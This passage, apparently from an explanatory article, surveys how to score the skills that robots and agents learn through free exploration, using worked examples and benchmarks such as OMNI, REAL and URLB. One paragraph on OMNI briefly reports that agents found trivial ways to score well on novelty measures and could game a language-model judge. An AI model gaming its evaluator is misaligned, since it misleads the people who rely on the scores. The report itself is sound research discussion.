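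Suppose the arm can be at the apple crate, the peach crate or the waste bin. Each policy spends some share of its time in each place, with later moments counting for less. The three shares add up to 1, so they fix a point inside a triangle whose corners stand for spending all the time in one place. The arm can't reach every point, because it takes time to move around. By mixing two policies, however, it can reach any point on the line between them, so the reachable points form a polygon inside the triangle. In a made-up case, the polygon has three corners of its own:

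| Policy | Apple crate | Peach crate | Waste bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort apples | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sort peaches | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Remove mouldy fruit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Removing mouldy fruit involves searching both crates, so even the policy that visits the bin most spends only a fifth of its time there.

If being in each place earns a reward, a policy's average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by the reward for that place. Because this sum is linear in the shares, at least one best policy always lies at a corner of the polygon, and each corner is the best policy for some reward. A complete set of skills would therefore include all three rows of the table.

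To see which ones the agent learns, it helps to write mutual information as an average distance:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄)

Here ρ_z is the list of shares for skill z, ρ̄ is the average of those lists over all skills, and p(z) is the probability of choosing skill z. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which measures how different two distributions are. The agent gets the highest total by giving probability only to the policies farthest from the average. Those policies lie at corners, so each skill it learns is the best one for some reward.

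In the example, mutual information is highest when the arm sorts apples half the time and peaches the other half. The average shares of time at the two crates and the bin are then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Each sorting policy is 0.45 bits from this average, but removing mouldy fruit is only 0.06 bits away, because it too divides time between the crates. Giving that policy any probability would lower the mutual information, so the arm never learns it as a skill. If the owner rewards time at the bin, the best learned skill earns 0.1 out of a possible 0.2. Yet removing mouldy fruit had the largest weight, 0.60, when the owner weighted the shed's tasks by the cost of mistakes.

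Allowing more skills doesn't solve this. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the agent learns at most as many different skills as there are states, unless the corners line up in an unusual way. This is because all the learned skills must be equally far from the average. With three states, two numbers specify the average and one specifies the distance. Three skills are enough to determine these numbers, and a fourth would normally be at a different distance. Any further values of z duplicate existing skills. But the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With four actions and 20 states, that is about a trillion corners, of which the agent would learn at most 20.

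### A good starting point for the worst case

The same paper also contains a favourable result, about the average of the skills rather than the skills themselves. Suppose the agent starts from some distribution of time over states, ρ, and an opponent then chooses the reward. The agent moves to a new distribution, ρ*, chosen to make this total as small as possible:

reward lost compared with the best policy + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

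The second term is the penalty for changing. The opponent picks the reward that makes the agent's smallest total as large as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best starting point against this opponent is ρ̄, the average over the skills that maximise mutual information. The worst-case total from there equals the mutual information.

In the fruit example, changing completely from the average to either sorting policy takes 0.45 bits, and changing to mould removal takes 0.06 bits. An arm that started as a pure apple sorter would need no bits to sort apples, but 2.1 bits to become a peach sorter. Starting from the average is therefore much safer if an opponent chooses the task.

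The owner of a packing shed has no such opponent. If 95% of requests are for apples and 5% for peaches, an arm that starts as an apple sorter incurs an average penalty of 0.105 bits, less than a quarter of the 0.45 bits it would incur from the "optimal" starting point. Under the same measure, the best starting point for known tasks is the average of their best policies, weighted by the intended-use distribution. The theorem applies when nothing is known about the task, and its worst case may be a task that nobody would ever set.

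It also assumes an idealised way of adapting. The agent moves straight to a new distribution over states, without having to collect data or work out which actions would produce that distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as somewhat unrealistic. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, add that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills, not from their average. They therefore define a different worst-case cost:

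worst-case adaptation cost = max over rewards r of min over skills z of D(ρ_z ‖ ρ_r)

where ρ_r is the distribution of the best policy for r. The fruit arm's worst case is now mould removal, at 0.5 bits from either sorting skill. By this measure, the skill that the arm failed to learn determines how badly prepared it is.

Yang and colleagues also show that two sets of skills can have the same maximal mutual information even though one set contains two nearly identical skills. They propose a companion score based on how well an observer can tell from the state whether a given skill or some other one is running. The score is the lowest value across all the skills, so a near-duplicate would lower it even when the mutual information is maximal.

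They then describe an algorithm that, in theory, finds every corner, a problem Eysenbach and colleagues had left open. An agent that found them all would have the best policy for any reward based on states. It would have every relevant skill, and so perfect recall. But its list could run to a trillion skills, hardly any of them relevant, so its precision would be very low. The owner would still need the intended uses to find the few relevant skills.

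### Interesting skills and useful skills

Another approach is to use something closer to human judgement to decide which skills are worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but people would soon find the exercise boring. Earlier researchers tried to measure how interesting a task is with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents found trivial ways to score well. Zhang and colleagues instead ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, roughly meaning worthwhile and sufficiently novel.

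They tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. To these they added 90 boring tasks, which were numerical repeats such as "collect N wood", and 1,023 tasks that were too hard for the agent. One agent practised tasks at random. Another favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing. The OMNI agent did the same, but GPT-3 also judged each task, and a verdict of "boring" multiplied the chance of practising it by 0.001 before rescaling. Zhang and colleagues counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

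| Choice of practice tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and interestingness (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The figures are medians over ten runs and exclude the 1,023 hard tasks because the agent always fails them. The OMNI agent learned more of both the boring and the interesting tasks, presumably because an agent that has learned to collect wood can often collect several pieces. Most of the 55 or 82 learned tasks in the table were repeats, so a reader who saw only the total would greatly overestimate how many different things the agents could do.

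In this experiment, judged interestingness clearly worked better than learning progress alone. The results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle. But the researchers had decided what counted as interesting. They removed survival from the game and kept the 15 tasks unrelated to it. They also classed repetition as boring, although a player may need to collect nine pieces of wood to build something. Repetition can also be most of an agent's intended use, as it is for a robot that lays tables with slightly different arrangements of cutlery or a robot arm that places thousands of apples in a packing shed.

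Interesting tasks can also be useless or unwanted. Peeling a grape is impressive for a robot arm, but the shed's customers want whole grapes. The prompt in *OMNI* sets the goal of "as many interestingly different skills as possible" and describes the environment and what the agent can already do. It doesn't mention the agent's users, so even a much newer model than GPT-3 would have to guess what this owner needs.

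Zhang and colleagues expect their judge to develop faults if agents optimise against it. A task generator trained to get high scores from the judge may eventually produce tasks that are rated interesting but aren't. They suggest updating the judge with human feedback, which could also adapt it to a specific field.

In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. An assessor could use the same check to group the entries in an inventory, where it might recognise that "stack four crates" and "stack five crates" belong together. To judge relevance, the assessor could also put the intended uses and their weights into the prompt and ask which entries serve them. The owner should check a sample of the answers, since a language model may well count a skill as relevant when it isn't,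 such as peeling grapes for a fruit shed.

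## Scoring the match between skills and uses

An assessor who has a list of weighted uses and an inventory of skills can use several methods to calculate how well the two match. These methods can rank the same two agents differently, because each one leaves something out.

### Two arms and six tasks

Suppose an owner is choosing between two robot arms that have practised freely in the same workshop. The assessor sorts what they learned into six kinds of task and measures competence at each as the share of trials that succeed. The owner gives four of the tasks weights that add up to 1. Nobody wants an arm to spin objects or knock them over, so those tasks have a weight of zero. All the numbers are invented:

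| Task | Weight | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Push | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Pick and place | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Pour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spin | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Knock over | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The plain average over the six tasks is 0.62 for A and 0.43 for B. A scores higher because it is very good at spinning objects and knocking them over.

Use-weighted competence replaces the equal weights with the owner's:

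use-weighted competence = Σ w(i) × C(i)

where w(i) is the weight of task i and C(i) is the arm's competence at it. For A the sum is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32, and for B it is 0.59. If requests arrive in proportion to the weights, B will succeed at 59% of them and A at 32%. The score answers the question most owners have, so it is a sensible main score for most assessments.

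The score leaves out anything with a weight of zero, so B would still get 0.59 if it also became highly skilled at knocking things over. The score also leaves out how an arm carries out a task, unless the definition of success includes that.

How an agent carries out a skill can matter a great deal. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) found this in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, using simulated agents in a round room with four hazardous areas. An existing method, LSD, rewarded the agent for learning skills that took it far in different directions. Their method added a reward learned from preferences, for which a labeller picks the better of two stretches of movement. In most of the experiments, including this one, a formula that favoured long, safe journeys replaced the labeller. A second controller, with no information about the hazards, then used each set of skills to travel to 1,000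 random goals.

LSD's skills reached 99.5% of the goals and the preference-trained skills reached 98.5%, so the two would score about the same on success alone. But the average safety cost was 12.0 for LSD's skills and 6.7 for the preference-trained skills. A third method, which put the preferences first and variety second, had a safety cost of 3.9 but reached 69% of the goals. An assessor therefore needs both the success rate and the safety cost, or a stricter definition of success under which crossing a hazard counts as a failure.

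### Scores for owners without weights

Some owners can say which goals count but not how much each one matters. For this case Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, propose a competence ratio. With a finite set of goals it is

competence ratio = (sum of C(g) over all goals g in G) / (number of goals in G)

where G contains every goal that satisfies the purpose. This is the graded score that gave the fruit-sorting arm 0.49 for its six arrangements. The ratio reaches 1 only if the agent can reliably achieve every goal in the set.

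If G consists of the four intended tasks, the ratio is 0.48 for A and 0.60 for B. This gap is less than half the gap in use-weighted competence, because reaching now counts as much as picking and placing.

Baldassarre and colleagues write the ratio with integrals because a purpose may allow a continuous range of outcomes, such as a cube anywhere inside a box. This implicitly weights each region by its size. If a cube may go in a large box or on a small tray, the box dominates the score because it contains more positions. An owner who cares about both equally should ask for a separate ratio for each.

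Neither the competence ratio nor use-weighted competence shows how much the agent learned that nobody needs. For that, the assessor can calculate the share of total competence that lies in intended tasks:

share = (sum of C(i) over tasks with a weight above zero) / (sum of C(i) over all tasks)

The share is 0.51 for A (1.9 / 3.7) and 0.92 for B (2.4 / 2.6). Nearly half of A's competence is in tasks the owner doesn't want.

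This score is easy to misread as a measure of ability. An arm that succeeds at one reach in ten and can do nothing else has a perfect share of 1. The share also rises when the assessor overlooks an irrelevant skill. If the assessor never discovers that A can spin objects, A's share goes up from 0.51 to 0.68. Showing results for relevant and irrelevant tasks side by side is often safer, as Cartoni and colleagues did by reporting success with purpose-related cubes separately from success with other cubes.

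### Precision and recall

Precision and recall come from the study of search engines, where precision is the share of results that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. For a set of skills they become

precision = relevant skills learned / all skills learned

recall = relevant kinds of skill learned / all relevant kinds of skill

Both measures need a rule for when a skill counts as learned. With a threshold of 0.5, A has learned four skills (reaching, pushing, spinning and knocking over), and two of them are relevant. B has learned three, and all of them are relevant. Weighted recall adds up the weights of the relevant skills an agent has learned instead of counting them. A gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and B gets 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8.

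| Score | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over six tasks | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Use-weighted competence | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Competence ratio | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Share of competence in intended tasks | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weighted recall | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Precision and recall are most useful together, because an agent can get perfect precision by learning one relevant skill and stopping, or perfect recall by learning everything its body can do. Researchers often combine them into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With weighted recall, F1 is 0.38 for A and 0.89 for B. But F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and few owners would agree, because a missing skill makes requests fail, while an unneeded one mostly wastes some of the arm's practice time.

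Precision also gives all irrelevant skills the same weight, so the assessor should list any misdirected ones by name next to the scores. Knocking things over would go on that list if the owner wants to forbid it.

### Asking people to label behaviour

The six tasks in the example came with names and weights, but a robot practicing freely produces thousands of unnamed movements, and somebody has to decide which are relevant.

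Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, had labellers do this while the robot was still learning. They saw a weakness in preference-based methods, including their own earlier one. A preference records which of two movements is better, but not what kind of movement either one is. A robot footballer trained on preferences may learn many ways of running forward and never learn to kick the ball.

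The new method works as follows:

1. The robot practises freely, with rewards for exploring and for making its skills distinguishable.
2. A labeller looks at short segments of movement. If a segment shows nothing relevant, the labeller marks it "irrelevant". Otherwise the labeller picks the relevant kind that fits best, such as "running" or "kicking the ball".
3. A neural network learns to predict these labels.
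4. The robot then earns an extra reward when the network recognises its behaviour as the kind it was supposed to produce. The method divides the skills equally among the relevant kinds, so the robot can't specialise in the easiest one.

Hussonnois and colleagues also compare how often each type of feedback is informative. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen segment is irrelevant, and suppose there are K equally common relevant kinds. A label provides information about a relevant kind with probability 1 − p, however many kinds there are. A preference about one particular kind is informative only if the first segment is of that kind and the second is not, which has probability

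q × (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) / K

If half of all segments are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time, while a preference is informative 19% of the time with two relevant kinds and 3% with 16.

The researchers tested this prediction in a simulated round room, where each relevant kind of behaviour was travelling to a particular sector. They tried 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 relevant sectors and gave each method 1,400 pieces of feedback. After training, they sampled 1,000 skills and measured precision, the share of those skills that were relevant, and recall, how much of the relevant sectors the skills covered. Labels worked better than preferences when there were many relevant sectors. The preference-trained agent already covered the sectors much less well at four, while the label-trained agent continued to cover them fairly evenly.

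This is one of the few experiments to measure precision and recall of learned skills directly. It is also an easy case, because the sectors have exact boundaries and all matter equally.

A harder test used four simulated bodies, each with four tasks such as running or hopping. The label-trained robots generally did better than robots trained without feedback. They also did better than preference-trained robots after further training on each task, but before that their lead was too small to be sure of. However, the relevant kinds were the test tasks themselves, and the simulated labeller used the tests' own reward functions, which gave the label-trained robots information that robots trained without feedback didn't have. The result is good evidence that telling a robot what is relevant helps, but it doesn't show how the robot would do on a relevant task that the labeller had left out.

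#### How rare relevant behaviour can be

When Hussonnois and colleagues chose segments at random for labelling, only 15% were relevant for the four-legged robot and only 2% for Hopper, a one-legged body. At 2%, a budget of 1,400 labels yields about 28 relevant examples, or seven for each of four tasks. The usefulness of a label can therefore be very low to begin with, even though it doesn't fall as the number of kinds grows.

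The researchers used active sampling to address this. The network predicts a label for each segment in a large batch. The method then discards the segments predicted to be irrelevant and sends the labeller an equal number from each relevant kind where possible. With this method, more than half the labels were relevant for every body, and 79% were relevant for one of them.

Active sampling makes good use of a limited number of training labels, but it would bias an estimate of precision. The 79% covers only segments the network picked because they looked relevant, so it is a poor guide to the robot's behaviour as a whole. An assessor can use active sampling to search for rare skills but should estimate precision from a separate random sample.

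#### When labellers disagree

Most of the labels in these experiments came from a program that compared the reward a segment earned with a fixed threshold. The closer the reward came to the threshold, the more likely the program was to label the segment relevant. To check these labels against human judgement, the researchers labelled 400 segments in the four-sector version of the room, which took about 20 minutes. They disagreed with the program 30% of the time. Some of the disagreement was random variation, but more importantly, the program often rejected paths that ended just outside a sector, while the humans tended to accept them.

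If the human labellers had accepted every segment on which they and the program disagreed, their acceptance rate would have been 30 percentage points higher than the program's. A difference that large could easily reverse a comparison between two agents. Ordinary users might disagree with the program even more, because these labellers knew the task well.

Training was less sensitive to the labels. The skills learned from human labels looked much like those learned from simulated ones, and deliberately making 10% of the labels wrong did only slight harm. A robot can average over many noisy labels, but when an assessor uses labels to measure precision, any consistent bias in them carries over to the score. It would help if the owner and at least one other person labeled the same random sample, then discussed the near misses before anyone calculated a score.

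### How finely to divide the tasks

Precision depends on how the assessor divides up behaviour, so it can change even when the arm's behaviour stays the same. If the assessor splits spinning into three skills, one for each colour of cube, A has learned six skills, of which two are relevant, and its precision falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If the assessor splits reaching by colour instead, four of the six are relevant and its precision rises to 0.67.

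The competence ratio has the same weakness. Splitting reaching into four tasks puts A ahead of B, by 0.66 to 0.64, because reaching is A's best skill. Use-weighted competence doesn't change if the four tasks share the original weight of 0.1.

Test suites for language models have this problem on a much larger scale. One well-known suite has 20 categories of function calling, meaning the use of software tools through code. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed the results of 109 models and found that the categories form only about seven distinct groups. For example, the separate categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript test nearly the same skill. They also studied a public leaderboard that averages six test suites for 4,576 models. Two of the six rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counts one ability twice. Removing one of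 those two drops the leading model to fourth place.

Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent things a set of tests measures. They take a table of scores for many models, subtract each test's average, and break what remains into independent patterns of strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The effective number of dimensions is

(Σ σ²)² / Σ σ⁴

which equals 1 if a single pattern explains everything and K if K patterns matter equally. For the leaderboard with six suites it is 1.7. The method needs results from many different agents, so it is no help to someone with one robot. Sha and Zhao also describe the result as an upper bound that depends on which models are in the table.

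Researchers disagree about whether repeating a task should affect an agent's evaluation. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) argues that adding a redundant copy should make no difference. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method unaffected by redundant copies cannot give important tasks more weight. A compromise is to give similar tasks less weight, as in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), but this requires a suitable measure of the distance between tasks.

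The objection seems right for measuring relevance. An arm's success with red crates may perfectly predict its success with blue ones, but if both jobs come up every day, both should count in full. The practical solution is to decide the weight of each use before dividing it among the variants.

### Thresholds and units of counting

Changing the threshold for a learned skill can make B look perfect or useless:

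| Competence must be above | Weighted recall, A | Weighted recall, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A's recall stays the same because its competences are all either very high or very low. B's competences are in the middle, so small changes in the threshold affect its recall. The OMNI experiments counted a task as learned at a success rate of 20%, which is reasonable for tracking what a game-playing agent is beginning to learn. A workshop that uses the arm to pour solvent would want a threshold much closer to 100%. The threshold should depend on how serious a failure would be, and may well differ from task to task.

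The assessor also has to decide whether to count kinds of skill or sampled skills. Suppose that of 1,000 skills sampled from a robot arm, 900 are ways of spinning a cube and 100 are ways of pushing one, and only pushing is relevant to the intended use. Counting kinds gives a precision of 0.5, while counting sampled skills, as Hussonnois and colleagues did, gives 0.1. Counting kinds is more useful for an owner who will pick skills by name, but counting samples is more useful if someone has to search through the skills or a controller will choose among them with little guidance.

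A third possible measure is the share of training effort that went into relevant goals. This reveals wasted practice, which a list of learned skills doesn't show. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that chooses its own goals from a large set, 80% of which are impossible. An agent that chose uniformly at random would spend about 400,000 of its 500,000 practice episodes on impossible goals. Those episodes would produce no skills, so the agent's precision could still be perfect.

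But effort is a poor measure of what the agent can do. A difficult but valuable skill may take most of the practice time, while a robot arm may learn to knock things over in a few minutes. Inventories are therefore better than practice logs for measuring what free learning produced, though the logs are better for measuring how much effort it took.

### Reporting results under several weightings

Suppose the same workshop gets a new contract and the owner changes the weights to 0.6 for reaching, 0.3 for pushing, 0.05 for picking and placing, and 0.05 for pouring. Use-weighted competence is now 0.79 for A and 0.68 for B, so A leads again. But B still leads on weighted recall, by 0.95 to 0.90. This is a good reason not to rely on recall alone, because both arms are above the threshold at reaching and pushing, so A gets no credit for doing them more reliably, while B gets a little extra for picking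 and placing.

Rather than name a winner, the assessor can report where the order changes. Because use-weighted competence is a weighted sum, the comparison comes down to the difference between the arms on each task. A leads whenever

0.2 × w(reach) + 0.1 × w(push) > 0.5 × w(pick and place) + 0.3 × w(pour)

B ranks higher until the weights are about 71% of the way from the first set to the second, so an owner who expects the work to fall halfway between the two should choose B.

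The assessor should also check whether a lead is larger than the measurement error. With n trials per task, the standard error of an arm's use-weighted competence is

√( Σ w(i)² × C(i) × (1 − C(i)) / n )

With 20 trials per task, the standard error of the difference between the arms is about 0.08 under either set of weights. B's lead of 0.27 under the first set is clear, but A's lead of 0.11 under the second could easily be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks with the largest weights, so extra trials on those tasks would reduce it most.

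Some recent test suites report this kind of sensitivity. *Dual Exam* (2026) compares ten agents on 1,088 items. Its main score gives every item the same weight, so physical tasks make up 48% of the total and scientific tasks 10%. The paper acknowledges that these weights "reflect inventory counts, not domain importance". Giving its four domains equal weight moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second, while GPT 6 Astra stays first. The choice between these two weightings therefore matters to someone who needs an alternative to Astra, but not to someone who wants the highest-scoring agent.

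The leader is also stable in *SQBench* (2026), a suite of 220 workplace-style tasks, where Kimi K3 comes first under the main weighting and all four alternatives. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares methods for finding the right stored skill, gradually varies the weight on one type of query. One method leads when that weight is zero, but another leads once it reaches 0.5. Readers who know roughly how common such queries are can see which result applies.

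Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random weightings of the six suites on the leaderboard. The model that leads under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the leader changed only 12% of the time. These percentages depend on how they generated the weights, and many of the random weightings are ones nobody would choose. In the workshop example, A would lead in about 19% of random weightings of the four intended tasks, but that figure is irrelevant to an owner who knows half the work is picking and placing.

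It is better to vary the weights only within the limits the owner considers plausible. If those limits are a lowest and highest value for each weight, the largest and smallest leads occur at the extreme combinations, so the assessor can check those few cases and report the range.

### Why these scores undercount instrumental skills

All of these scores treat each kind of task separately, so they can miss instrumental skills. In the example, the owner gave reaching a weight of 0.1. If nobody ever asked for reaching by itself, its weight would be zero and B's precision would drop from 1.00 to 0.67, even though B can't pick anything up without reaching for it.

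Use-weighted competence gives some credit for instrumental skills, because an arm that reaches well will succeed more often at picking and placing. But it gives this credit only when the arm completes the whole task. An arm that can reach, grip and lift but always drops the cube at the last moment may need only a little more practice, yet it scores zero for picking and placing, the same as an arm that can't do any of it.

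The purpose framework of Baldassarre and colleagues allows a robot to create its own purposes to serve the ones it already has. But the competence ratio for "visit the person upstairs" would still leave out opening doors, because an open door doesn't by itself satisfy that purpose.

Human labels can have the same gap, because a labeller looking for running and kicking may mark a robot footballer's attempts to stand up after a fall as irrelevant. The labelling program that Hussonnois and colleagues built lets people add new categories as they go, so an attentive labeller could add "getting up".

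Experiments with language-model agents suggest that the undercount may be large. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) gave agents pools of stored skills that mixed the correct skill for each task with others. As the pools grew, the correct skill's share of a Gemini model's skill use fell from 16.9% to 0.7%, but the model's task success rate stayed around 36–39%. The paper suggests that related skills may still have provided part of the procedure. Alternatively, the model may have been able to do many of the tasks without any stored skill, in which case the low share was accurate.

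Until somebody settles such questions, the assessor can report precision as a range. If spinning might help A turn a cube to fit into a box, A's precision ranges from 0.50, if spinning counts as waste, to 0.75, if it counts as instrumental. Testing the arm without the skill would narrow the range, but removing a skill is much easier when skills are separate files than when they share one neural network.

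## Testing on unseen tasks after free exploration

An assessor needs competence figures to calculate any of these scores, and gets them by testing the agent. The test tasks should be new to the agent, because a robot arm that has practised with one crate may be able to pack only that crate, and its owner will want it to pack others too.

The usual test has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent practises without external tasks or rewards. In the test phase, the assessor sets tasks that the agent knew nothing about while exploring, and scores the results. Baldassarre compares the two phases to childhood, when curiosity guides much of what people learn, and adulthood, when they mainly use what they have learned to get what they need.

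Real agents don't always keep the phases apart. Baldassarre notes that a robot might learn to handle an object while doing a job for its user, and GenericAgent practises between requests. The assessor can still test such an agent by saving a copy on a given date and testing only the copy, so that the test tasks don't influence what the original practises next.

### Why the agent should learn little during the test

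If the agent can practise the test tasks for long enough and earn rewards for them, the test phase becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Even an agent that never explored may then catch up. Suppose an assessor tests two copies of an arm on packing grapes, only one of which has explored, and gets these made-up competences:

| Practice on the task | With exploration | Without exploration | Difference |
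|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 10 attempts (few-shot) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 attempts (fine-tuned) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The fine-tuned arm has the highest competence, but its score contains almost no information about what it learned while exploring. Long practice also makes agents harder to compare, because some learn faster from rewards than others. The assessor should therefore allow little or no learning during the test, and compare the agent with a copy that did not explore but got the same amount of practice.

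### The REAL competition

*REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot competition built around the two-phase test, called REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning). The scenario is a robot that will help tidy a kitchen. A simulated arm with a gripper stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. A camera views the table from above.

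Exploration lasts 15 million steps of five milliseconds each, or about 21 hours of simulated time. In the hardest version, the robot has no ready-made movements and no information about what an object is. The objects stay where the robot leaves them, so it has to make sense of a new arrangement after each contact. Most reinforcement-learning experiments avoid this difficulty by resetting the scene.

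The test consists of 50 goals. For each one, the robot sees a target arrangement of objects, the objects are moved to different positions, and the robot has 10,000 steps (50 seconds) to restore the arrangement. The robot may keep learning during the test, but Cartoni and colleagues expect this to help little in so short a time. All 50 attempts together last a thirtieth as long as the exploration.

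The score for one goal is

M = Σ exp(−c × d(o))

where d(o) is the final distance between object o and its target position. The constant c gives an object 0.25 if it is 10 cm away, so the score halves with every 5 cm. An object exactly in place earns 1, which makes the ceiling 1 with one object and 3 with three. The final result is the average over the 50 goals.

The same researchers built a set of systems called REAL-X to attempt the benchmark. While exploring, the robot stores what the scene looked like before and after each action. During the test, it searches for a chain of up to ten stored actions that leads from the current scene to the target. It almost never sees exactly the same scene twice, so it starts by treating only very similar scenes as equivalent, then loosens this rule until it finds a chain.

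With one object and only camera images to go on, the average scores were:

| System | Ready-made pushing action | Direct joint control |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions in the test | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| REAL-LD (random exploration) | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| REAL-ILD (exploration that seeks change) | 0.234 | 0.149 |

REAL-ILD clearly learned something useful, since it scored about 11 times as high as random actions with the pushing action and four times as high with joint control. But 0.234 is far below the maximum score of 1. A robot that always left the object 10.5 cm from its target would get the same score.

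The average also hides a large difference between goals. The ready-made push works only along the tabletop, so it can't achieve the 25 goals that involve the shelf. If REAL-ILD scored zero on those, it must have averaged 0.47 on the other 25. With joint control, REAL-LD learned to knock objects off the shelf but never to put them on it. That gap is serious if the robot is meant to tidy a kitchen, but not if it will be used only at the table.

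More exploration did little to improve these results. Only about one in six random pushes moved the object by more than a centimetre. REAL-ILD learned to predict which actions would change the scene, and by the end about half its actions moved the object, but its score rose by only 0.012. REAL-LD's score began to level off after about 8 million steps, and most of the gain came in the first 2,000 actions. Cartoni and colleagues suggest that the robot should look for actions its planner is missing, such as ones that get an object onto the shelf, instead of collecting more actions.

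REAL-LD did much worse when there were two objects. With the pushing action, it scored 0.095 out of 2, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

### URLB and its near-perfect scores

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set out a two-phase test that many researchers have since adopted. It uses three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- Walker, a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip.
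- Quadruped, a four-legged body, has to stand, walk, run and jump.
- Jaco, an arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach each of four positions.

The agent explores for 2 million steps. It then fine-tunes on each task for 100,000 steps using that task's reward. Its score is a percentage of what an ordinary reinforcement learner achieves after training on that task alone for 2 million steps.

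Laskin and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it works for almost any agent, including those that can't take a goal as input. They compared eight exploration methods, and the best scored between 40% and 70%. In half of the 18 comparisons, exploring for longer made no difference to later performance or made it worse. When agents received exact positions instead of images, an agent that hadn't explored did about as well as most of those that had.

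Methods that learn a set of distinct skills lagged behind methods that seek surprising or varied experience. No skill-based method had the best average on any of the 12 tasks. Learning skills may still be useful, however, because Laskin and colleagues fine-tuned all the agents in the same simple way, and acknowledge that skill-based ones may need a different approach. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, have since reported state-of-the-art results on URLB with a skill-based method.

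Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, came close to solving the version that uses images. Their agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of its actions, and uses it to plan. The average scores show how much each change contributed:

| Agent | Explored first? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQv2, no world model | No | 17.7% |
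| Disagreement, no world model | Yes | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2, with world model | No | 28.2% |
| Plan2Explore, with world model | Yes | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with better fine-tuning and planning | Yes | 88.9% |
| Full method, which also explores differently | Yes | 93.6% |

Exploration made a large difference to agents with a world model. But better fine-tuning and planning then raised Plan2Explore's score from 76.6% to 88.9% without changing how it explored, so that rise is not evidence of more relevant exploration.

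For the arm's four tasks, Rajeswar and colleagues kept the world model but discarded the behaviour the agent had learned while exploring, because that behaviour made the targets harder to find. The high score on these tasks is therefore good evidence that the agent had learned how the arm moves, but no evidence that any of its exploratory skills were useful.

Rajeswar and colleagues also warn that URLB's environment is almost identical in the two phases, which helps agents with world models. They tried adding delays, noise and changes to the robot's body during fine-tuning. Agents that had explored still did better than agents trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps, but they want future benchmarks to include such changes. Even a new starting position can matter a great deal, as it did for the walking robots Park and colleagues tested.

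Despite the near-perfect result, researchers still use URLB to compare methods. *SEMDICE* (2025) uses the original 12 tasks with the same 2 million and 100,000 steps. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds four tasks in which a body called Cheetah walks or runs, forwards or backwards.

The 2026 paper also trains its agents on ExORL, a set of recordings from other exploration methods. So does *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), which scores agents without fine-tuning and studies fine-tuning separately. An agent that learns from recordings doesn't choose its own experience, so its score may show how well it uses the recordings, but not whether it would have practised anything useful.

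Another problem is that, although the tasks are new to the agents, researchers know all 12 after years of use and can adjust their methods until the scores improve. Even in the original study, Laskin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept the best.

### Building structures the agent has never seen

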